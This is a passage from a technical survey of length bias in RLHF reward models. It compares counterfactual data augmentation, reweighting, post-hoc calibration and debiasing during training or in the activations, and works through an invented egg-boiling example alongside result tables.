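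In the small model used so far, two answers with the same content have log-odds of b × (difference in length), so a label on such a pair is evidence about b alone. If length should not matter, the right label is a tie. Bradley-Terry training can represent a tie by including the pair twice with opposite labels, since the loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal. The three recipes below instead train on pairs that have a winner, so their results depend heavily on how the winner is chosen.

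One invented example illustrates all three. The question is how long to boil an egg. The good answer gives times for soft, medium and hard yolks, and the poor one gives only the time for hard. Each answer has a plain version and a padded one, and a length-biased reward model scores the four versions as follows.

| | Plain, 60 tokens | Padded, 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer (three times) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
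| Poor answer (one time) | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The better content earns 0.3 and the padding earns 0.6, so the padded poor answer beats the plain good one.

### Checking whether the winner still wins at equal length

Kim and colleagues start with 699,000 labelled pairs from seven sources. They discard the labels and use a reference reward model, OpenLLaMA-3B, to pick the winners. They sort answers into five length bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, and treat answers in the same bin as equally long. They then sample 50,000 pairs in which the winner is longer and in a different bin, excluding the most extreme differences. The padded poor answer falls in the third bin and the plain good one in the second, so that pair would qualify.

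GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then writes two kinds of variant. Content-fixed variants keep an answer's meaning but change its length to match the other answer's, for instance by adding or deleting filler, repeating a point or paraphrasing. Length-fixed variants keep the length but change the content, for instance by removing details or swapping facts. In the example, the model would trim the poor answer to 60 tokens, pad the good one to 160, and write a 160-token version of the poor answer that gives the wrong time.

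A classifier checks whether the meaning stayed the same or changed as intended, but the check is weak. Kim and colleagues trained it on these same variants, using the requested type of edit as the label, so it may have learned to recognise the type of edit instead of a change in meaning. It rejected less than 1% of about 945,000 variants.

The reward model scores each original answer against the content-fixed variants of its rival. A preference flip is a comparison in which the winner changes. In the example, trimming the poor answer lowers its score to 0.7, below the good answer's 1.0. Padding the good answer raises its score to 1.6, above the poor answer's 1.3, so both comparisons flip. The flip ratio is the share of comparisons that flip, so five flips in six comparisons give a ratio of 0.83. Kim and colleagues count a pair as length-biased when the ratio is above one half, as it was for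 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). Most ratios were close to 0 or 1, so a slightly different threshold would probably have reclassified few pairs.

The flip test detects only the cases in which length decides the winner. Suppose the padded good answer (1.6) is compared with the plain poor one (0.7). Padding again adds 0.6 to the good answer's score, but the answer still wins with 1.0 after trimming, so there is no flip. The 47% therefore understates how often padding raises a score.

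For each biased pair, Kim and colleagues keep the variants that caused a flip and relabel them with the new winner, so the plain good answer now beats the trimmed poor one. They also add pairs in which an original answer beats its length-fixed variant, assuming the variant is worse. Removing duplicates leaves 412,286 training pairs, slightly more than half of them of this second kind. Some labels in this second group are doubtful because one method of writing length-fixed variants is elaboration. In the paper's example about a musician's albums, the elaborated variant names two hit songs that the original left out, yet it would count as the loser.

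The rewriting produces new training pairs whose two answers are about equally long, so they leave b undetermined, as length-matched human comparisons do. Kim and colleagues expect repeated training on such pairs to weaken the reward for length gradually, but nothing in the small model would cause this.

They tested several 3-billion-parameter reward models on two sets of pairs. The first is RewardBench, a public benchmark in which the better answer is known. The second comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, and contains only pairs in which the preferred answer was at least two bins shorter. Random guessing would score 50% on either set.

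| Reward model | RewardBench | Arena pairs with a shorter winner |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48.6% | 24.9% |
| Same model, all weights retrained on the new pairs | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Same model, light retraining (LoRA) | 49.7% | 24.8% |
| Base language model trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| ODIN, which separates length from quality inside the reward model | 49.6% | 46.3% |

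Full retraining removed most of the preference for longer answers. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, removed none of it. This would be expected if the new pairs contain no evidence against the old value of b, so that b changes only when training disturbs the whole model. Kim and colleagues offer a different explanation, that LoRA had little effect because the part of the model that outputs the score was frozen.

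The corrected reward models may not detect good content either. A model with b = 0 and some ability to detect quality should score well above 50% on the Arena pairs, because people preferred the chosen answers even though they were much shorter. On RewardBench, the existing model's accuracy ranged from 33% on safety to 72% on easy chat questions, while the fully retrained model stayed between 49% and 53% in every category. Kim and colleagues describe this as more balanced performance, but random guessing would also score about 50% in every category.

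The policies are better evidence for the method. Kim and colleagues trained them with PPO and compared their answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval. The policy trained with the existing reward model won 28.5% of comparisons. Those trained with the two corrected models won 30.7% and 32.6%, although their answers were only slightly more than half as long. Adjusted for length, the win rates were 19% with the existing model and 36% and 37% with the corrected ones. When the researchers replaced Llama-2 with a Llama-3.1 model, correcting the reward model raised the adjusted win rate from 7.1% to 12.5% and the unadjusted rate from 8.4% to 9.3%.

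It is unclear how reward models that do no better than guessing on benchmarks could train better policies. Perhaps they can still rank the policy's own answers, which differ from the benchmark's. Brevity alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the ODIN policy also wrote short answers and won only 11% of comparisons. However, the researchers trained that policy with different software and settings.

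### Adding the feature to losing answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues wanted to bring reward models closer to people's preferences, so they compared the two using skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of test pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of a feature. Miscalibration is the share in which its choice differs from the majority of three human judgements. A model can match people on skew and still have high miscalibration. If people prefer the padded version in only the first 50 of 100 pairs, and the model prefers it in only the last 50, both prefer it 50% of the time but they disagree on every pair.

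To make a test pair, GPT-4o rewrites an answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The two rewrites form the pair, so any general effect of rewriting affects both answers. Crowd workers in the United States and Britain judged four of the five features, and three of the authors judged vagueness because those questions required technical knowledge. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) similarly tests for length bias by lengthening a chosen answer, shortening the result and comparing the two scores.

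The skews Bharadwaj and colleagues measured differ considerably between features. Four open reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, compared with 33.7% for people. The models preferred list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often.

The remedy uses the preference data on which all four reward models had trained. The researchers look for pairs in which neither answer has the feature, and GPT-4o adds it to the rejected answer, which is still labeled as rejected. In the egg example, GPT-4o pads the poor answer and leaves the good one plain. The reward model scores the padded answer 1.3 and the good answer 1.0, so it ranks the new pair wrongly. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough for a noticeable effect.

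Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed. The effect varied by feature, and the estimates are imprecise because each feature had 100 test pairs.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
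| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

For length, the models chose the longer version much less often but agreed with people only slightly more. If every changed decision was a switch away from the longer version, about 9 decisions in 100 moved towards people's choice and about 6 moved away. The models had learned to favour length less in general, without learning when people think extra words are worthwhile.

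Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The intervals for both increases include zero, so the increases could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues plausibly suggest that training overcorrected because there was no excess preference to remove. The models had favored lists no more than people did, and had favored sycophancy less.

The recipe is likely to overcorrect because the feature appears only in losing answers. In the small model, the log-odds that the plain good answer beats the padded poor one are 0.3 − b, where b is the length weight per 100 tokens. The loss on this pair is 0.85 at the starting value of b = 0.6, 0.55 at b = 0, and 0.34 at b = −0.6. Since the loss keeps falling as b goes negative, training on this pair pushes b past zero, and the reward model can learn that padding marks a bad answer.

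Adding a mirror-image pair, in which the padded good answer beats the plain poor one, would prevent this. That pair has log-odds of 0.3 + b. The combined loss is 1.11 at b = 0 and 1.20 at b = 0.6 or −0.6, so zero is now the best value. The reward model then scores the good answer higher regardless of which answer is padded.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added 250 ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs to the training data for lists and jargon, partly to reflect how often those features normally occur. This didn't prevent the apparent overcorrection for lists. They added none for length, but after training the models still preferred the longer version in about 45% of pairs, more often than people did. The short training had evidently stopped well before producing any aversion to length. Pooling 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness gave similar results to training on each feature separately, and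 lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

### Earlier and later versions

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *OffsetBias* that a collection of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction. Each of their 8,504 pairs sets a sound answer against one that looks better but contains a serious error. The researchers first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers with a specified bias, but had trouble getting answers of the right difficulty and found that asking for specific errors worked better.

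For 3,062 of the pairs, GPT-4 slightly alters the question and answers the altered version. That polished answer is the rejected one in the pair, and the preferred one is a correct answer to the original question, often from a weaker model. For the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer with a flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. One check then removes answers that were unintentionally correct, and a later check removes pairs that two existing judge models already get right. Together, the checks remove about 60% of what the models wrote.

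Adding these pairs to a reward model's training data raised its accuracy on length-bias cases from 41.2% to 82.4%, but that test has only 17 distinct pairs, so this is a change from 7 correct to 14. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. On questions where a familiar fact makes the wrong answer tempting, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 58.3%. Park and colleagues recommend using the pairs only as a supplement to other preference data.

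GPT-4 wrote nearly 90% of the losing answers, while the winners came from various models. A reward model could therefore do well on these pairs by giving GPT-4's style lower scores, and Park and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs have the same weakness, since GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answers. However, GPT-4o had rewritten both answers in every test pair, so a learned penalty on rewritten text can't easily explain the drop in skew they found.

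Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models trained on a collection that includes OffsetBias, and the models still preferred longer versions far more often than people did. A modest number of counterexamples in a large mixture is evidently not enough to remove the length bias.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds two useful controls to the practice of rewriting the rejected answer. The researchers keep a rewritten pair only if the chosen answer is still substantively better, and they train a second version of each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. They report the following accuracies on RewardHackBench, a benchmark of answers that exploit reward models' weaknesses.

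| Reward model | Original | Ordinary extra data | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of each gain. On a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, it produced only a fifth to a third of the gain for the first two models, so the rewriting itself did contribute. Comparing a reward model before and after counterfactual training, without a control trained on ordinary data, may overstate how much the rewritten pairs helped. Padding was one of the six targets, but the results don't show its effect separately.

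### Using rewrites to reweight the original pairs

Rewrites used only as a diagnostic don't need labels. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the chosen answer, measures how much the edit changes the reward model's margin, and gives the original pair less weight if the change is large.

Fixed rules, rather than a language model, make the edits. For chat and safety questions, the rules strip formatting, remove repeated sentences and filler, neutralise confident or flattering phrases, and shorten the chosen answer if it is much longer than the rejected one. Separate rules for mathematics and code leave equations and working code unchanged.

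An edited answer must differ from the original but have a token overlap with it of at least 55% for ordinary text, 75% for code and 85% for mathematics. Edits to mathematics and code must also preserve every number. A pair with no valid edit keeps its full weight.

For each remaining pair, the current reward model computes a sensitivity s:

s = average absolute change in the margin + μ × share of edits that make the chosen answer lose,

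where μ sets the penalty for a lost win. The weight of the pair in the Bradley-Terry loss is then max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose annotators chose the padded good answer about eggs over the plain poor one. The margin is 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. Removing the padding reduces it to 0.3, a change of 0.6, so the pair gets a weight of 0.4. If annotators had instead chosen the padded poor answer over the plain good one, removing the padding would change the margin from 0.3 to −0.3. The change is also 0.6, but the chosen answer now scores lower than the rejected one, so the penalty lowers the weight further.

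The label in the first case was correct, but reweighting still cut the pair's influence by 60%. Like label balancing, reweighting weakens the evidence from long winners whether or not they were the better responses. It is better targeted, however, because it acts on the pairs where length is currently contributing to the score.

The weights need to be updated as the model trains. Liu and colleagues trained reward models from two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. When they computed the weights once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench (a benchmark that varies the style of good and bad answers) was 66.4%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. When they updated the weights continually after a short warm-up, accuracy rose to 73.1%.

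| Benchmark | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench | 83.2% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

The gains are largest on the hard pairs, where superficial features are least reliable, but even there the smaller model only rises to chance accuracy. The larger model gains less on every benchmark in the table. These scores combine the effects of all the edits, so they don't show how much of the length bias the edits removed.

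In the small model, reweighting should reduce b, but not to zero. As b falls, removing padding changes the margin less, so the weights of long winners rise back towards one. The original imbalance then pushes b up again. b would settle between zero and the value it would reach on the unweighted data.

Liu and colleagues also tried training on the edited pairs, with the edited chosen answer as the winner. Average accuracy across the three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4%, and to 73.8% when these pairs had more weight. The rules may have removed useful content along with the padding, which would matter more in a training example than in a diagnostic. The result isn't direct evidence against Bharadwaj and colleagues' recipe, which edits the losing answer and starts from a trained reward model.

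### Who decides which answer wins

In these studies, people did not judge the new training pairs. The labels come from other sources, each of which can fail in a different way.

| Study | What changes | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, equal-length pairs | Either answer's length | The reference reward model's scores |
| Kim and colleagues, degraded answers | One answer's content | The instruction given to the rewriting model |
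| Park and colleagues | A new losing answer, with an error | The instruction, with a check by GPT-4 |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | The losing answer gains the feature | The original pair |
| He and colleagues | The losing answer gains the feature | The original pair, with a check that the winner is still better |
| Liu and colleagues | The chosen answer loses surface features | The original pair; the edited answer gets no label |

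Kim and colleagues depend on the reference model most heavily. They assume that its choice reflects content once the lengths match, but the model may have other biases or be bad at judging content. They also keep only the variants that change its choice. If trimming an answer deletes something useful, the trimmed answer is more likely to lose, and so more likely to enter the training data labeled as losing because of its content.

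A label carried over from the original pair is safer at first, because the losing answer was already worse before the rewrite. It can become wrong if the rewrite adds something of value. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of lengthening, the rewrite adds suitable activities and a daily duration to an answer about the benefits of exercise, and a reader might reasonably prefer the longer version. The check used by He and colleagues would remove such a pair if the improved answer had become as good as the chosen one, provided that the language model it relies on doesn't itself favor longer answers.

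People could label the rewritten pairs instead. They would catch rewrites that had improved the losing answer, but their labels would also reflect any preference they have for length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test pairs, people chose the longer version about a third of the time, even though the rewriting was supposed to add only words.

School mathematics avoids most of this, because an answer key determines which answer is correct. Fein and colleagues used padded mathematics answers to test reward models, but the same method could produce training pairs in which a plain correct answer beats a padded wrong one, and others in which a padded correct answer beats a plain wrong one. These pairs would provide reliable evidence that padding shouldn't override correctness. It is much less certain whether a reward model trained on them would generalize to requests for travel advice, where extra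 detail is often welcome.

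## Correcting the reward instead of the data

If a reward model favors longer answers, it seems simpler to measure each answer's length and subtract the extra reward than to write padded answers and label them. Subtraction needs no annotators, and it works even on a reward model whose developers never published their training data. It is also fast. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, report correcting 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single CPU.

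In the small model, a correction should remove b × length from the score and leave the content part unchanged. Researchers have applied this correction to the finished scores, to the loss that trains the reward model, and to the internal activations that produce a score. In every version they have to assume something about the shape of the length term, and in most they also have to assume how much of the relation between score and length comes from bias rather than content.

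### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

The length penalty is the simplest correction:

r′ = r − λ × length.

Subtracting λ times the length from the reward requires data only to choose λ, and it takes almost no computing. The correction is exactly right only if the bias is linear in length, with the same slope for every prompt.

The egg question shows how the choice of λ matters. To its plain good answer and padded poor one, we can add a curt, 20-token version of the poor answer, which the same reward model would score at 0.46.

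| | Tokens | Original score | λ = 0.6 per 100 tokens | λ = 1.5 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt poor answer | 20 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Plain good answer | 60 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Padded poor answer | 160 | 1.30 | 0.34 | −1.10 |

With λ = 0.6, the good answer ranks first and the two poor answers tie, as they should. With λ = 1.5, the curt poor answer ranks first. Any λ between 0.3 and 1.35 puts the good answer first, but the range applies only to this reward model and these lengths.

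Reward models score on very different scales, so one λ can't suit them all. Huang and colleagues tried the same λ, 0.001 per character, on public reward models. Eurus-RM-7B's scores run into the hundreds, and the penalty left its correlation with length unchanged at 0.31. A model trained on Park and colleagues' OffsetBias pairs had almost no correlation with length to begin with (−0.04), and the penalty pushed it to −0.30. Putting every model's scores on a common scale first helped a little, raising the penalty's average gain on RewardBench from 2.18 to 2.75 points.

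### Fitting the penalty to the scores

Huang and colleagues let the scores determine the size of the penalty. They collect a pool of scored answers, fit a curve of reward against length, and subtract the curve:

r′ = r − (fitted reward at that length).

The method fits reward against length using LOWESS, a procedure included in standard software. To find the fitted reward at 800 characters, for example, it takes the answers closest to that length, by default a third of the pool. It gives each a weight of (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is the answer's distance from 800 and D is the distance of the furthest answer included. It then fits a straight line to the weighted points and takes the line's value at 800. Finally, it repeats the fit three times, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the curve.

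The curve can bend, so the reward for length may level off or reverse. The more doubtful assumption is that long and short answers are equally good on average, which would mean that any trend in the scores with length is bias.

Suppose a pool contains only 60-token and 160-token answers to the egg question. If half of each group are good, the average scores are 0.85 and 1.45, and subtracting each group's average from its scores removes exactly the 0.6 that padding adds. If a quarter of the short answers and three quarters of the long ones are good, the averages are 0.775 and 1.525. Subtraction then removes 0.75, so padding now lowers an answer's score by 0.15. Label balancing can also overcorrect when longer answers are better on average. Huang and colleagues use a factor γ to scale the subtracted curve up or down, which can offset the overcorrection, but the scores alone aren't enough to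 determine γ.

On RewardBench, the fitted curve improved 33 reward models by 2.93 points on average, and the worst loss was about one point. (The paper's headline figure of 3.11 comes from applying the length penalty first, then the curve.) Not all of this gain is evidence of a better reward, because the benchmark favours any shift towards brevity. Always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% on RewardBench and 90% on its hardest chat questions. The average gain was in fact largest, at 3.14 points, with γ = 1.4, which removed 40% more than the fitted trend.

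The average correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, but this also means little because the curve was fitted to remove that trend from the same answers.

Two other tests are more informative. In the first, Huang and colleagues had five language models answer normally, concisely and verbosely, and measured how much a reward model's evaluation of them varied with the instruction. For eight reward models with a clear length bias, the correction reduced this variation from between 21% and 38% to between 9% and 12%. In the second, they used the same reward models to rank up to 184 language models, and compared the rankings with one based on people's votes at Chatbot Arena. The correction improved agreement for six of the eight. For FsfairX, for example, the rank correlation rose from 0.906 to 0.951. Agreement fell for the other two, in one case from 0.868 to 0.822. The votes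 were not adjusted for length, so correcting the reward models for length would not necessarily improve agreement.

To test the effect on a policy, the researchers took 60,000 prompts with five answers each, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and trained on the pairs with DPO. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Original rewards | Length penalty | Fitted curve |
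|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

The crude penalty produced most of the improvement in three of the four cases. The curve's further advantage with Gemma isn't due to shorter answers, because the penalty's answers were shorter (1,491 characters against the curve's 1,798 with FsfairX). Both corrections also recovered part of the performance the policies had lost on eight ordinary benchmarks after DPO. With Llama and FsfairX, the benchmark average was 62.7 before DPO, 60.5 after training on the original rewards and 61.9 with the fitted curve.

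About 150 RewardBench pairs gave nearly the whole gain, and the pairs need scores but no labels. The method also works for other countable features, and correcting for headers, lists and bold type raised RewardBench scores by 1.86 points. Correcting formatting and length together raised them by 2.58 points, less than correcting length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the two features overlap and the method doesn't account for that.

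### Separating length from quality during training

A team with the original preference data can build the correction into the reward model. This takes a full training run but no new writing or labeling. Singhal and colleagues got poor results with penalties during PPO, which is one reason to correct the reward model before the policy starts to learn from its scores.

*ODIN* (2024) attaches two output heads to one language model. Each head is a linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a number. The sum of the two numbers predicts the label, and the loss has an extra term:

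|ρ(quality score, length)| − ρ(length score, length),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation. Minimising it drives the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score.

*ODIN* reports better quality at a given length than tuned baselines, with both PPO and ReMax, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. However, Pearson correlation detects only linear trends, so a quality score that rose with length up to 200 tokens and fell afterwards could still show no Pearson correlation with length.

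Shen and colleagues had earlier divided the work between two separate models, in a scheme called a product of experts. For each answer, the combined reward is proportional to

main expert's reward × bias expert's reward.

The two models train together on the original labels. The main expert has 7 billion parameters and the bias expert has 560 million. The bias expert also uses a higher learning rate, which tends to make a model pick up coarse patterns. Random noise added to its input obscures the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact. When the bias expert already predicts a label from length, the main expert can reduce the training loss less by learning the same shortcut. Only the main expert provides the reward for training the policy.

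This method makes no assumption about the curve and never measures length, but the bias expert may also learn other patterns that remain despite the noise, including some that people have good reason to like. In a plot of answers from the starting model, an ordinary reward model's scores rose with length, while the main expert's scores were spread more evenly.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, share the aim of counterfactual pairs. But they consider it very hard to turn an answer of length 100 into its exact counterpart of length 50, so they impose a weaker condition that needs no rewriting. The scores should be statistically independent of length. They sort answers into length bins and minimise

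Bradley-Terry loss + λ × Σ MMD(scores in one bin, scores in another),

where the sum runs over pairs of bins. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are.

The bins allow for a bias of any shape. But requiring scores to be independent of length is too strict if the long answers in the training data really are better, because it lowers their scores to match the rest. A second version, which seems more sensible, applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. Long answers can then score higher on average, but only because annotators chose more of them.

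Independence can also be too lenient a requirement, and Wang and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. A reward model that favoured long recipes and short proofs might show no overall relation between reward and length, yet still be biased on every prompt. They report that the method reduces length bias, sycophancy and two other biases.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* combines a fitted curve with retraining, in a method called FiMi-RM. The first stage trains an ordinary reward model and lets it become biased. In the second stage, a small network receives only the length of each answer and learns to predict that reward model's scores. The third stage retrains the reward model with the loss

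Bradley-Terry loss + |ρ(reward, reward predicted from length)|,

and alternates every eight steps between updating the reward model and updating the small network, so that the curve keeps up with the bias that remains.

The curve it found rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattens, with a slight fall in some cases. One fixed λ would therefore be too small for short answers or too large for long ones. (Some of the early rise may be deserved, because a ten-word reply often leaves something out.)

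The researchers trained on 30,000 pairs from a public collection of Anthropic's, using eight A100 GPUs. They then had each reward model relabel another 8,000 pairs and trained policies on those with DPO. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with those of the model they started from. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when the rejected answer is longer | Policy's win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average tokens |
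|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 61.7% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 62.9% | 57.7% | 227 |
| *ODIN* | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63.2% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 62.2% | 174 |

The retrained model lost 7 points of accuracy on pairs where the chosen answer was longer and gained 9 on pairs where it was shorter. These changes nearly cancelled out because the chosen answer is longer in 58% of the pairs, so overall accuracy only fell from 70.1% to 69.8%. The most persuasive result in the table is the unadjusted win rate, which rose by more than 5 points even though the answers became about a third shorter. With Gemma 2 9B, it rose by less than 2 points.

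### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct a trained reward model by changing its internal representations. The model encodes the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h, which a final linear layer turns into the reward. If verbosity corresponds to one direction in the space of hidden states, removing that direction from h should remove the reward for verbosity.

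They find the direction by taking correct answers to school mathematics questions in a concise and a verbose version. They average the hidden states of the verbose answers, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a vector p, called a probe. For each new answer they then replace h with

h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α is the strength of the correction, normally 1. If w is the vector of weights in the final layer, the new reward is

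r′ = r − α(p·h)(w·p).

The second factor, w·p, is the reward model's weight on the verbosity direction. It is positive if the model rewards verbosity and negative if it penalises it, so the same operation can correct a bias of either sign. With a length penalty, someone must first work out the sign of λ. The method assumes that one direction captures most of the bias and that little else of value lies along it, but it doesn't assume anything about how the bias grows with the number of tokens.

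A two-number example shows why the second condition matters. Let h consist of content and verbosity, and let the reward be content + 0.5 × verbosity. Two answers with content 2 and 3, both with verbosity 3, get rewards of 3.5 and 4.5. Correcting with a probe that points exactly along verbosity subtracts 1.5 from each reward and keeps the gap of 1. If the verbose versions also had better content, p might be (0.6, 0.8) instead. The corrected rewards would then be −0.1 and 0.3, which reduces the gap to 0.4.

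This could happen in practice, because the instruction for writing the verbose answers is to add more explanation and context. The mathematics results suggest that the damage was small. Llama 3.1 8B wrote all the answers for that test, including the padded ones. The table shows how often each of the five reward models preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one, before and after the correction.

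| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

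DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length. Its 83.7% score came entirely from favoring verbose answers, and the correction lowered it to chance. The four newer models, trained on data curated against verbosity, had the opposite bias, and padding made each of them more likely to choose the wrong answer. The correction removed most of this effect in three of them, with almost no change on concise answers. In the fourth, Skywork's Llama model, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

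On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, the newer models' scores rise with length, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.47, so these models don't penalise length everywhere. Perhaps longer answers are often better there, or perhaps the models penalise padding only in mathematics. The correction slightly increased these correlations and cut DeBERTa's from 0.61 to 0.07, so the probe had the intended kind of effect outside mathematics. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues show that this loss is reliably smaller than 5 points, but that is a generous margin, since 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

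They also used the corrected models for best-of-N selection with 64 answers per prompt. On mathematics questions, the average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa. On AlpacaEval prompts, after adjustment for length, the corrected choices beat the original ones for four of the five models and lost for AllenAI's. Huang and colleagues' curve did worse in most of these comparisons because a trend fitted across all prompts can miss the trend within a single prompt.

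The probe is built from counterfactual pairs, each a concise correct answer and its verbose rewrite, so this approach is close to the one it was meant to replace. Fein and colleagues built most of their benchmark probes from 500 examples, about as many as Bharadwaj and colleagues used for each feature. The probe needs no retraining or preference labels, but it still depends on rewrites that change verbosity and nothing else of value.

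Even the rewriting is difficult without an answer key. For AlpacaEval, the researchers built new probes from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts. These answers can differ in content as well as length, so the probes may remove some of both.

### Biases that one direction does not capture

Fein and colleagues applied the same method to other biases, and it worked well for hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After the correction, the drop was below 2 points for every model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork's Qwen3 8B model had almost always scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one. Afterwards it still did so 70% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 50% of the time on those it got wrong, so the correction did not simply make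 it favor hedging.

The correction for stated confidence was more sensitive to α. The researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for higher confidence and the answer's correctness. With α = 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3 8B model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for its Llama model. The Llama model kept its original correlation at α = 0.5, and both models' correlations vanished at α = 1.5. So α, like λ, may need tuning for each model, which requires some examples with known right answers.

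Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list. On multiple-choice questions, the correction reduced this bias significantly in three of the five models. DeBERTa improved most. On mathematics, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. Skywork's Llama model had a much smaller bias, which did not change.

The method did not reliably correct sycophancy. To test for it, the researchers added a user's guess to the question and kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without it. The models still preferred to agree with a wrong guess between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this in many cases, but it also reduced helpful agreement. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, the rate at which Skywork's Qwen3 8B model agreed with wrong guesses fell from 37% to 16%.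 On questions that it would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with correct guesses also fell, from 57% to 17%. For AllenAI's model on mathematics, agreement with wrong guesses rose from 76% to 89%.

The likely reason is that agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong look similar in the hidden state. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the two apart. The classifiers' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. For verbose against concise answers, AUC was at least 0.99 in all four newer models. Removing one direction lowered these values to between 0.51 and 0.77, with the highest in the smallest model, so even length may leave traces in other directions.

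The fifth bias is a preference for the style of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.37 for the smallest Skywork model and text typical of Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers consider both this bias and sycophancy too complex for a linear correction. The evidence for this is weaker for style than for sycophancy, because removing one direction lowered the style classifiers' scores to between 0.53 and 0.62, about as low as for length.

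## Keeping the preference for length that people really have

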